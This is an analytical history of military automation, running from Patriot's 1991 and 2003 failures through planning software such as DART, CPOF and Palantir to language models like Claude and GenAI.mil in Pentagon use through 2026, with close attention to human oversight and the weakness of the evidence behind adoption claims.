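The Army had two weeks' warning. Israeli crews used recorders, and on February 11 their data showed a 20% shift after eight hours. The Army released corrected software on February 16. On February 21 it warned users about "very long run times" but did not say how long, because officials assumed that nobody ran a battery for that long. They had not used the Israeli data to work out how long Patriot could run before it failed. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The new software reached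 Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

Patriot's designers expected it to move often and run for only a few hours at each site. Parnas had warned that software depends on such assumptions, though here the Army itself changed the conditions. An endurance test before the war would probably have exposed the fault, and the Army ran one afterward.

### Patriot's friendly fire in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Fox News reported in *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* that in another incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter, and the fighter's pilot bombed the system's radar.

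Patriot had two main modes. In semi-automatic mode it fired only after an operator approved, and in automatic mode it fired unless an operator stopped it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, recalls in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that he once asked an engineer where the automatic firing logic came from. The engineer said it came from Safeguard, the missile defense system that the Army had briefly operated in North Dakota. Automatic firing made sense against nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot had to work in crowded skies, and the Army's initial guidance was not to use automatic mode.

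That changed in 1991, because Scuds arrived too fast for people to control each step. Hawley writes that the Army came home "very full of itself" and began to trust the automatic mode far more than it should have. He argued against this in 1992 and drafted a paper on the risks, without success. The Army thus came to rely more on the machine partly because of a success rate that nobody had established.

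In the first shooting, Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Afterward, commanders tried to put a person back in control by setting the launchers to standby, so that someone could check the target before a missile launched. They left the computers in automatic mode. Then a battery reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, apparently because of radio interference. The battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but because the computers were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired at once and destroyed the F/A-18.

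An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director, who could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand was unfair and that the board was judging with hindsight. The director had either not known or not remembered what the order would do, so the new safeguard depended on a detail that was easy to forget in combat.

Training had made such mistakes more likely. The Army's investigators criticized "rote drills" that left little room for judgment, and *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes a culture of "trusting the system without question". Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. The developers did not fully fix the problem, and the crews' training did not include the warnings. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

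Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team identified two main causes, which Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* calls undisciplined automation and automation misuse. Designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators, without checking that people could do it. The crews had relied on the computer too much. Hawley was partly defending a position he had held for years, but a separate review supported him on the main points.

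That review came from the Defense Science Board (2005), whose panel included Robert Everett, the SAGE veteran who had doubted DARPA's plans in 1984. The review called Patriot's missile defense "a substantial success". Crews had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. Critics noted that these missiles were easier targets than Scuds. Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, quoted in *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003), added that Patriot had failed against low-flying cruise missiles.

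The board described three weaknesses behind the friendly fire but warned that investigators often lacked the data to establish exact causes. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot batteries received too little information from other radars and could be "very much alone". The mostly automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but not this war, in which allied aircraft flew 41,000 missions and Iraq launched only a few missiles at the areas Patriot was defending.

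A fairly accurate system could be so dangerous because even a very low error rate produces many false alarms when almost everything in the sky is friendly. Two aircraft were lost in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. But Patriot crews fired at only 11 targets, so friendly aircraft were 18% of them.

The board wanted operators to have more control and recommended training them with confusing scenarios and surprises. Hawley later wrote in *Controlling Armed Robots* that, after 25 years of experience, the Army was backing away from the fully automatic mode, "albeit slowly".

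### Is a person in the loop enough?

People were supervising the computers in all these cases, in which 321 people died, but the failures called for different remedies. The captain of the *Vincennes* needed to trust his computer's data more, while the Patriot crews in 2003 needed to trust their computers' classifications less. At Dhahran, a change in the crew's trust would not have helped, because the computer had discarded the Scud before anyone could decide whether to fire. The officials who had the Israeli data were best placed to help, since they could have told every battery to restart its computer a few times a day.

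Human approval is therefore not enough to catch a computer's errors. The person also needs information that does not come from the same calculation. Suppose a computer mistakes 10 friendly aircraft for missiles. An operator who can check another radar might catch nine of the errors, but one who sees only the computer's label has no good reason to reject any. In 1980, warning crews at NORAD and the Strategic Air Command could compare the false numbers on their screens with direct reports from satellites and radars. The Patriot crews had much weaker connections to other sources and less time to check them.

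Training also matters. Hawley wrote, in a passage quoted by Breaking Defense, that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Organization plays a part too. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, compares Patriot with Aegis to argue that military services can use similar technology in very different ways.

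*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, places more weight on design and argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a system is in service. The Patriot case only partly supports this. Crews could not undo the design decision to make automatic mode all-or-nothing, but the Army changed the software six times during the 1991 war and could have changed the training at any point in the following 12 years.

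Removing people would not necessarily have been safer. Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type, and its operators had labeled Flight 655 "assumed enemy" under a standing rule, so a fully automatic system following that rule might also have fired. Accident reports also leave out most cases in which people prevented a mistake. Hawley heard of several near misses involving friendly aircraft in 1991, but only as anecdotes. Without a count of the mistaken shots that crews stopped, nobody can say how often human approval worked.

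## Planning and command software that users adopted or refused, 1991 to 2018

Between 1991 and 2018, American military staffs adopted some planning and command software and avoided other programs that their own services had paid for. A planning staff has hours or days to consider a computer's advice, while a missile crew has only seconds. Planners who dislike a program can usually go back to slides and spreadsheets.

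### DART and the Gulf War deployment

The U.S. Transportation Command plans how to move forces overseas. Its plans are databases that list every unit and shipment with its route and dates, and a large one has about 40,000 entries. In 1990 planners kept these lists on the WWMCCS network, whose Honeywell computers had caused NORAD a lot of trouble. Creating or changing a list often took longer than the crisis it was meant for, according to Berliner, Thacker and McCormack (1992), in *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description*.

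DART let a planner do this work at a desktop workstation. The planner loaded a list, searched it for errors, and entered the available ships, aircraft and ports. A simulation then estimated arrival times and graphed what would be late. If a plan sent 9,000 tons a day through a port that could unload 6,000, for example, 30,000 tons would be waiting after ten days. The planner could select every shipment bound for that port in a given week, move some of them to another port with a single command, and run the simulation again. Berliner and colleagues, who worked for companies involved in the project, write that this cycle had often taken days and now took minutes.

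They also admit that DART's functions were "not new capabilities". Other systems already did all the main tasks in some fashion, but planners lacked the modern workstations, relational database and graphical display that businesses and universities already had.

DART was the first product of a planning initiative run by DARPA and the Air Force's Rome Laboratory. The main developer was the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), whose *The Common Prototyping Environment* (1997) gives the dates. Work began in early 1990. The developers showed the concept to the Transportation Command on July 25 and again on August 3, the day after Iraq invaded Kuwait. They installed the first software in mid-August, and DARPA then redirected the project to support Operation Desert Shield, the deployment to Saudi Arabia. The command's planners wrote their requirements that fall while the programmers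 were already building the software. Planners at the Transportation Command and the U.S. European Command used it during the winter.

DART's formal testing was much more limited. BBN's partner SRA wrote the test plan, test report and user manual, all dated November 16, 1990. The developers were therefore judging their own work, and the shared date suggests that SRA wrote the documents after most decisions had been made. But users judged DART every day, and they could report faults and request changes. The developers held 12 progress reviews between January and October 1991.

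BBN reports that DART "was credited with" cutting routine plan analysis from three days to one, but doesn't say who credited it or how many plans were timed. Berliner and colleagues set more ambitious targets, such as analyzing three courses of action within two hours, but these targets don't show what the software achieved. As with the Navy's FRESH, the time saving is believable, but nobody appears to have checked whether the plans were better.

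### Did DART repay 30 years of AI research?

DART is best known for the claim, made in the Department of Commerce's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* (1994), that this one application "reportedly more than offset" everything DARPA had spent on AI research in 30 years. The report's summary gives no source or calculation for this.

The claim grew as people repeated it. Tate (1996), in *Smart Planning*, cites the Commerce assessment but omits "reportedly" and says DART repaid all of the U.S. government's investment in AI, not just DARPA's. Tate was introducing a volume of research from the same planning initiative, which had a budget of about $66 million for 1989 to 1998. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's widely used textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* attributes the original version to DARPA itself.

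Saved working hours alone could hardly have repaid DARPA's spending on AI research. Suppose DARPA had spent $500 million over the 30 years, and that DART saved 100 planners two days each on every plan, at $500 a day. That is $100,000 per plan, so it would take 5,000 plans to repay the research. Any saving on this scale must have come from using ships and aircraft better, which is possible because the deployment was so large. *Army Experiences with Deployment Planning in Operation Desert Shield* (Stucker and Kameny, 1993), a RAND study, reports that the Army alone selected nearly 300,000 troops for deployment and unloaded more than 400 ships on the Arabian peninsula. Even a small improvement could have been worth a great deal, but measuring it would have required an estimate of what the same movements would have cost without DART.

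DART also came too late for the first wave of forces, which moved between August and October 1990, and BBN says only that planners used it for "portions" of the operation. The Commerce assessment nevertheless says it "solved the logistical nightmare" of moving American forces to the desert. The planners had no finished plan and had to improvise. Stucker and Kameny credit the deployment's success to the attitude and intelligence of the people involved, together with modern planning procedures and computerized information. But they found that the computer systems hindered the work, and that by the end people had "patched together" a variety of them.

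Even if DART saved hundreds of millions of dollars, it is unclear how much of that was a return on AI research. According to the textbook, AI techniques generated the transport plans. But at the end of 1992 Berliner and colleagues still described automatic plan generation as an intended function, and wrote that DART concentrated on changing existing lists. Much of its benefit came from databases and graphical displays that anyone could buy. I think the claim should be treated as unverified, though DART was useful.

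### SOCAP, which wrote the plan itself

The initiative's next demonstration, the System for Operations Crisis Action Planning (SOCAP), was far more ambitious because it was supposed to produce the courses of action themselves. The research institute SRI International built it around SIPE-2, a general planning program that breaks a goal into smaller goals until only actions are left.

Skidmore, in *Crisis Action Planning and Replanning using SIPE-2*, explains how SOCAP handled its main scenario, protecting a country from its neighbors. The user or the program first chose a type of mission, such as a show of force. SOCAP then listed the enemy threats, set a goal of countering each one, picked a unit to do it, and worked out how to get that unit there in time. At any step, the user could choose from a list of options that met the constraints. If the situation changed, SOCAP could trace which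 later decisions depended on the old facts and repair the plan.

In January 1992 SRI demonstrated SOCAP at U.S. Central Command and the Pentagon. SOCAP listed the major forces, another program added supporting units and supplies, and DART checked whether the available ships and aircraft could move them all on time. In SRI's final report on the project, *Decision Support for Transportation Planning in Joint COA Development*, Bienkowski (1996) wrote that the demonstration showed the "feasibility (but not the operational effectiveness)" of the approach. Skidmore, who worked for the Air Force laboratory that sponsored the project, went further and wrote that SOCAP had shown AI could speed up crisis planning, but gave no timings.

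SOCAP's knowledge came from a teaching scenario at a military staff college. It had between 50 and 100 planning operators (descriptions of actions and what they require) and about 1,200 facts. SIPE-2 could not reason about time, so SOCAP might report that two operations were competing for a unit even though they would take place on different days. The researchers later fixed this by connecting SIPE-2 to a separate program for reasoning about time. SIPE-2 also treated every constraint as absolute, whereas a human planner who cannot meet every deadline lets the least important one slip.

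Bienkowski reports a more basic objection from critics, who argued that human planners do not work down neatly from the general to the particular, and that a program like SIPE-2 could not represent principles such as economy of force. Bienkowski answered that the critics overlooked SOCAP's most useful abilities, which were exploring "what if" questions and handling tedious detail. The answer is reasonable, but a program valued for those abilities is closer to an assistant like DART than to a machine that writes plans.

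For its last trial, SRI connected SOCAP to a program that Air Force officers already used to plan air campaigns. An officer would enter objectives, such as disrupting the enemy's transport, and SOCAP would turn them into specific tasks. The team wanted to know whether SOCAP's plans were as good as a human planner's and how fast it would be on a realistic problem. But the team had no tool for evaluating plans and not enough money to encode the necessary knowledge, so it settled for showing the software working.

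At the first one, in November 1994, prospective users took little part because they were busy with other items on the agenda. In March 1995 the team tried again with two officers from Checkmate, an Air Force planning group in Washington. Colonel Bob Plebanek liked seeing how tasks depended on one another, but he found SOCAP's actions hard to follow and did not want to hand control of planning to a "black box". He asked which criteria SOCAP used and what each alternative would cost.

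SOCAP was running in automatic mode that day, although SRI had spent years making it interactive, so Plebanek was partly objecting to how the team had set it up. One colonel's reaction is weak evidence about officers in general, but Skidmore had described the same reluctance earlier, noting that no part of the military was using a program that generated plans and that commanders wanted to stay in charge. SRI planned to add explanations next, which MYCIN had offered two decades before.

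### Command Post of the Future

In the late 1990s DARPA started Command Post of the Future (CPOF), which was meant to help commanders understand a situation and decide faster, with smaller staffs. Early research covered speech and pen input and new displays. The software that soldiers eventually used contained little AI. A small Pittsburgh company, MAYA Viz, built it around shared screens.

A typical workstation showed maps, tables and charts on three monitors. If an officer dragged a report of a roadside bomb onto a map, it appeared for everyone who had that map open. A commander could look at a subordinate's working screen while they talked over a voice link, without waiting for someone to make slides. Users arranged the screens as they liked, so the programmers did not have to predict how each headquarters would work.

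The 1st Cavalry Division, under Major General Peter Chiarelli, took CPOF to Baghdad in 2004, while it was still a DARPA project. Developers and trainers went too and changed the software in response to officers' complaints. FRESH's programmers had done much the same at their Pearl Harbor test bed, but CPOF was being used in a war. The division held its daily briefings over the system, so commanders across the city no longer had to drive to headquarters on roads that might be mined.

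That benefit was real whether or not anyone made better decisions. Nobody ran a controlled comparison of divisions with and without CPOF, so the evidence for the original promise of faster and better decisions is mostly users' praise and later units' requests for the system. Those are signs only of trust and adoption, but they are stronger signs than log-in counts because the officers could have kept using slides.

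The Army had an official program for the same job, the Maneuver Control System. In 2006 the Army took over CPOF from DARPA, made it part of that program and paid for training and maintenance. Chiarelli rose to command the ground forces in Iraq and later became the Army's vice chief of staff, so the software had a senior supporter during the years when many prototypes lose their funding.

CPOF suited the war in Iraq, where headquarters stayed in one place for months and had fairly steady satellite links. By the mid-2010s the Army was preparing to fight opponents who could jam those links and shell any headquarters that stayed put. It also wanted to stop maintaining a separate program for each staff section. In 2018 it chose SitaWare, a commercial product from the Danish company Systematic, as the basis for a new system called the Command Post Computing Environment. The new system replaced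 CPOF over the following years, after CPOF had been in service for well over a decade.

### Deep Green and the futures of a battle

DARPA made a much bolder promise with Deep Green, which began in about 2008. The name alluded to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion. John Surdu, the Army officer who managed the program, wanted to give a brigade commander a tool that would simulate many possible futures during a battle. It would warn the commander when events were moving toward a bad one, early enough to prepare another option.

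The design had three main parts. In the first, a commander would sketch a plan on a map while explaining it aloud, and the software would turn the sketch into instructions for a simulation. The second, called Blitzkrieg, would simulate combinations of friendly and enemy options. The third, Crystal Ball, would compare reports from the battle with those simulated futures, update the odds of each and alert the commander when a decision was coming.

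The number of futures grows very quickly. If each side has three options at every decision point, there are nine combinations after one decision and 9⁶, or 531,441, after six. At one second per simulation, running them all once would take about six days. Deep Green was supposed to avoid this by dropping futures that had become unlikely and concentrating on the rest. This is sensible, and faster computers help too.

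Unlike a chess program, which knows the rules, sees the whole board and can list every legal move, a brigade commander does not know where all the enemy's units are, and the enemy may do something nobody drew on the map. In that case every simulated future is wrong, and Crystal Ball can only report which one is closest to what is happening. In 1985, Parnas had made the same objection to simulated missile attacks. The odds also depend on the simulation's assumptions about how well each side fights, which are hard to check before a war.

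Contractors built prototypes of several parts, but the complete system never went to a brigade in the field. The sketching tool, which made an existing task quicker and left the judgment to the officer, lasted longest. Its developers kept working on it under the name Sketch-Thru-Plan and reported that users could enter a plan considerably faster with it than with CPOF.

There is little public evidence about why the rest did not enter service. Surdu left DARPA before the program was finished, and no Army office had a budget ready for the result. The Army was also fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan at the time, and a simulation of brigades maneuvering against each other would have been little help with decisions such as which village elders to trust. Either problem might have kept the software out of service even if it had worked perfectly.

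### DCGS-A and the units that asked for Palantir

The Army's Distributed Common Ground System (DCGS-A) was an official program that eventually cost billions of dollars. It was supposed to give intelligence analysts access to hundreds of sources, from drone video to informants' reports, but analysts in Afghanistan complained that it was slow, hard to learn and unreliable when the network was poor.

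Some of them had seen an alternative from Palantir, a Silicon Valley company whose software let an analyst search many databases at once and draw links between, say, a phone number, a bomb maker and a village. Palantir also sent engineers to work alongside its users. In July 2010 Major General Michael Flynn, the senior American intelligence officer in Afghanistan, sent the Pentagon an urgent request for better analytical tools, writing that analysts lacked what they needed to use the information they had. Several units asked for Palantir by name. The Army granted some of the requests but delayed or refused others, offering DCGS-A instead.

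In 2012 the Army put DCGS-A through an operational test in New Mexico and Texas. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation concluded that the system was not effective, not suitable and not secure against cyberattack. Servers failed every few hours, and the part that handled top-secret information did not work properly. The Army removed that part, and the Pentagon approved the rest for full fielding in December 2012. A later version did much better in a 2015 test, but the director's office found it complex and said users needed constant practice to keep their skills.

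Palantir never went through a comparable test during those years. The evidence in its favor came mostly from interviews and surveys of soldiers, who generally liked it, but their satisfaction does not show that they found more bomb makers with it. In April 2012 the Army's test command circulated a favorable assessment from Afghanistan that recommended installing more Palantir servers. Officials withdrew it and issued a version in May without the recommendation, which looks bad for the Army.

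The Army had a serious defense of DCGS-A, although it didn't help analysts who needed an answer that night from a system that had just crashed. DCGS-A also had to control sensors, process images and provide weather and terrain data, while Palantir mainly did one of these jobs, though an important one. Officers worried that Palantir's data would be hard to share with other systems and that the Army would become dependent on a single supplier. They thought better training would solve many of the complaints. Palantir also had allies in Congress and spent money on lobbying, so not all the pressure came from soldiers.

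In 2016 Palantir sued over the Army's plan to hire a contractor to develop the next version of DCGS-A from scratch. A 1994 law requires agencies to consider commercial products before paying for new ones. That October the Court of Federal Claims ruled that the Army had not properly done so and stopped the purchase. An appeals court upheld the decision in September 2018, and neither court decided whose software was better.

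The Army had already changed its approach by then. In March 2018 it selected Palantir and Raytheon to compete for a contract worth up to $876 million, and had soldiers try both companies' products before it chose. Palantir won in 2019. (It also became a leading contractor for Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to apply AI to drone video.)

### What went with adoption

| | Who wanted it | What testers or users established | Who paid for upkeep | Outcome |
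|---|---|---|---|---|
| DART | DARPA, then transport planners in a crisis | Plan analysis reportedly fell from three days to one | DARPA at first; permanent funding still uncertain in 1992 | Planners used it in the Gulf War and afterward |
| SOCAP | DARPA and Rome Laboratory | The software could produce plans for prepared scenarios | Research contracts only | Demonstrations |
| CPOF | DARPA, then a division commander | Units in Iraq used it daily and praised it | The Army, from 2006 | In service until a commercial product replaced it |
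| Deep Green | DARPA | Parts worked as prototypes | No service | Only the sketching tool continued |
| DCGS-A | Army headquarters | Failed its 2012 operational test, did better in 2015 | The Army | In service despite complaints |
| Palantir | Analysts in the field | Users liked it in surveys; soldiers tried it against a rival from 2018 | Individual purchases at first, then the Army | Official contract after a lawsuit |

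DART, CPOF and Palantir sped up work that staffs were already doing and left the decisions to them. Their developers worked near the users during a war and could take only days or weeks to fix a reported problem. SOCAP and most of Deep Green were designed to do part of the commander's thinking, which no staff had asked for. The first three also depended less on complete data. A shared map is useful even if some reports are missing, but a simulated future may be badly wrong if the missing reports are the ones on the enemy's main force.

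Passing an operational test had little to do with adoption. DCGS-A failed one but still went into service because it had a budget and an office to run it, even though many analysts did not trust it. Many analysts trusted Palantir, but for years it had no such budget and the Army did not fully adopt it. Neither the Army's adoption of DCGS-A nor analysts' trust in Palantir shows which system led to better intelligence.

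These cases are too few to tell which condition mattered most, because the three programs that users liked all had wartime demand, nearby developers and modest aims. DART and SOCAP are the closest to a fair comparison, since the same initiative funded both at about the same time. But DART had a customer in an emergency and SOCAP had a teaching scenario, so SOCAP's greater ambition may not be what kept it out of service. Central Command might have tried SOCAP if Iraq had invaded Kuwait two years later.

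The Army could have learned more about the effects of CPOF in Iraq, where some divisions received it before others. Evaluators could have recorded how long each headquarters took to respond to similar attacks and whether it sent the right units. Divisions differed in their commanders and districts as well as their software, but with a year of records from a dozen brigades, evaluators could probably have detected a large effect.

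## How language models entered military staffs, 2017 to 2026

In April 2017 Robert Work, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, created a small team to get machine learning into military use quickly. Drones over Iraq and Syria were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Under Project Maven, the team paid companies to train neural networks on labeled pictures, so that software could mark vehicles, people and buildings for an analyst to check. The first version reached analysts in the Middle East that December. Maven did not involve language at first, but it later brought language models into wartime headquarters.

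### From drone video to the Maven Smart System

Google was one of Maven's contractors. When its role became public in 2018, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the work, and some resigned. Google responded to the protest that June by saying it would not renew the contract and publishing principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Other contractors, including Palantir, continued working on Maven. Google removed the ban on weapons from its principles in February 2025. Ten months later, its Gemini models were the first in the Pentagon's general chatbot.

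The XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters in North Carolina, turned Maven into a tool for running operations. In 2020 the corps began a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which software searched satellite images for possible targets, officers chose among them, and artillery or aircraft fired. Engineers worked beside the staff and changed the software between exercises, as CPOF's developers had done in Baghdad. The resulting Maven Smart System shows detected objects, friendly units and available weapons on one map, and officers can take a target from detection to approval without retyping its details into another program.

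Emelia Probasco of CSET, who studied the corps in 2024, reported its estimate that about 20 people using Maven could match a targeting staff of some 2,000 in the Iraq war that began in 2003. The corps also wanted to be able to make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That may be long enough to confirm a tank in an open field, but too short to find out whether a building is still a barracks.

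In 2023 Maven became a program with its own budget, a transition most of DARPA's prototypes never made. Officials counted more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and, according to DefenseScoop, more than 100,000 by September 2026.

Language models reached military staffs through Palantir, which built the Maven Smart System. In November 2024, Palantir, Anthropic and Amazon announced that American intelligence and defense agencies could use Claude, Anthropic's language model, on Palantir's platform. Maven's users used Claude to analyze intelligence data, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), which carries a BBC report.

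### The first chatbots and Thunderforge

Military staffs began trying language models within months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. In July 2023 Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, who ran a series of Pentagon data experiments, told Bloomberg that a model working with secret data had taken 10 minutes to answer a request that could keep a staff busy for hours or days. He called the trial highly successful but did not think the technology was ready for general use. Like FRESH's 90 minutes, the figure did not measure the quality of the answer.

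The next month the Pentagon set up Task Force Lima, which spent 16 months studying where such models might help and what could go wrong. Meanwhile the Air Force Research Laboratory launched an experimental chatbot called NIPRGPT for unclassified work, and the Army built one called CamoGPT. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, later described such tools as "homebrew, bespoke models". He said about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began in January 2025 (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*).

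Thunderforge was more ambitious because it was meant to help write war plans. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, chose Scale AI to lead the project, with software from Anduril and Microsoft. The first intended users were the American commands in the Pacific and Europe. AI agents, which are language models that can carry out several steps and operate other programs, would help planners draft courses of action and test them in simulations. Bryce Goodman of the Defense Innovation Unit said existing planning methods were decades old and too slow for modern war.

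DARPA had promised something similar in 1983 and again with Deep Green. Language models remove one obstacle, because they can work from existing plans and manuals, whereas SOCAP's builders had to encode each action by hand. But the enemy can still make a move that nobody has thought of, which was Deep Green's main difficulty. The announcement of Thunderforge gave no figure for how much faster or better planning should become, so its results cannot be compared with a stated target.

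In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would, among other things, "enhance military decision making", for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to warfighting. Tools based on these prototypes now run on classified networks. Many of the pages are heavily redacted, so outsiders know less about what these companies promised than they knew about DARPA's goals in 1983.

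### The 2026 strategy and its deadlines

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for what the administration calls the Department of War. (Only Congress can change the department's legal name.) Hegseth wanted the department to:

- put the newest models into service within 30 days of their public release;
- add a clause allowing "any lawful use" to its AI contracts within 180 days, which meant by July 8;
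- hold first demonstrations of seven "pace-setting projects" by July.

One of the seven projects, Agent Network, was to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Another, Ender's Foundry, was to improve simulations. Each project had one leader, who had to report progress every month. A new board could waive internal rules that slowed the work. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed the risks of "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not behave quite as their users intend.

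Anyone can check whether the Pentagon met these dates, which is a strength, but the dates only commit it to delivering models on time. A model could be in service on day 30 and give worse advice than the one it replaced.

The Pentagon also struggled to move quickly. In February 2026 it announced that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, its general chatbot platform. *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) reports that officials in June expected it the following month. It arrived on August 31, about eight weeks late. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that it had gone through months of security testing. Such testing is a good reason for delay, but it protects data and doesn't establish whether the chatbot's answers are right.

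### Who uses GenAI.mil, and for what

GenAI.mil opened on December 9, 2025, to about three million service members, civilian employees and contractors, and Hegseth told them to make it part of their daily work. The Pentagon's figures since then are hard to reconcile. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, reported 1.5 million daily users in June. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reported almost 1.7 million users on July 2. On September 22, Mazol said that 1.7 million people had used the platform and that about 500,000 seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. A day or two later, another senior official claimed more than 2 million users in one week, according to Graham (2026) in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

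A platform can't have more users in one week than it has ever had, so Mazol may have been quoting the July total, or the two officials may have been counting different things. The June figure can't have meant daily users unless two-thirds of them had stopped by September. Mazol's 80,000 people were using earlier tools in January 2025, so the growth to 1.5 million took about 17 months, not six. The estimate of 500,000 regular users, about one in six of those with access, is the most informative figure, but Mazol offered it as an impression.

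Most of the known uses are office work. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the military version of ChatGPT is for unclassified documents about planning, policy, logistics and administration. A person familiar with OpenAI's work gave travel forms as an example. Officials have also described using the platform to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). Congress relies partly on these reports to learn whether military programs work, so a plausible false statement in one could do more harm than a mistake on a travel form.

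Officers can use GenAI.mil only for planning that doesn't involve classified information. Targeting and war planning happen mainly on classified networks, where Maven runs. Mazol said the Pentagon would also extend the most advanced models to its secret and top-secret networks. The GenAI.mil totals don't show how many planners or targeting officers rely on a language model, and officials have not published separate figures.

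Some staff use AI because they have to. One official quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) said that staff who bring in work they haven't run through AI at least once "don't get to come into my office". The official wanted them to learn a new skill, which is reasonable, but the rule also raises usage figures whether or not the work improves.

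A second unnamed official warned against overselling the technology. This official paid for Claude at home and estimated that 20 minutes with it accomplished as much as four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil could not read an inbox or build agents. Yet in April the Pentagon had said its workforce had created 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil. Either the official lacked access to that feature or the Pentagon was using "agent" to mean something much simpler. The time comparison is one person's guess, but it suggests that some of the Pentagon's keenest users were getting much less from the platform than from a commercial product.

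### What is known about use in operations

The strongest evidence that American forces have used a language model in operations is a court order. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprints part of the order, dated April 8, in which three judges wrote that the Department of War began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations". The reprinted part does not name the operations.

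The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on February 28, 2026. On March 11 Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, said publicly that they were using a variety of AI tools to sift large amounts of data and that people made the final decisions about what to shoot. He did not name a product.

The more specific accounts rely on unnamed sources. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that American forces had used Claude, through Palantir, in the January raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. In March The Washington Post reported that Maven, with Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets in Iran, ranked them and supplied their coordinates. These reports are plausible, because Under Secretary of Defense Emil Michael has confirmed that Maven's users had access to Claude. But a count of suggested targets doesn't show how many were wrong,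 or how many of the wrong ones officers rejected.

On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, according to Iranian officials. The New York Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in March that a preliminary American inquiry had blamed outdated information about the site. The report did not establish that a language model was involved. Still, old data is a danger for every such system, as it was for FRESH. An officer who checks a target against the same old file the software used will not catch the mistake.

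### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Neither limit clearly ruled out software that suggests targets to an officer who then decides, so the dispute was mostly about uses that might come after decision support.

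The main events, from the court's account, news reports and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, were:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Fall 2025 | The Pentagon asks Anthropic to drop all its limits as part of a plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil |
| February 24, 2026 | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" |
| February 27 | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for some to phase them out; Hegseth forbids military contractors to do business with the company |
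| March 3 | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| March 9 | Anthropic sues in two courts, because Hegseth had used two different laws |
| August 27 | Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco strikes down one designation and the wider bans |
| September 25 | A federal appeals court in Washington upholds the other designation by two votes to one |
| October 5 | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Claude |
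| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the two limits. He said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. A better model could remove the objection about reliability but would make the legal problem worse. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

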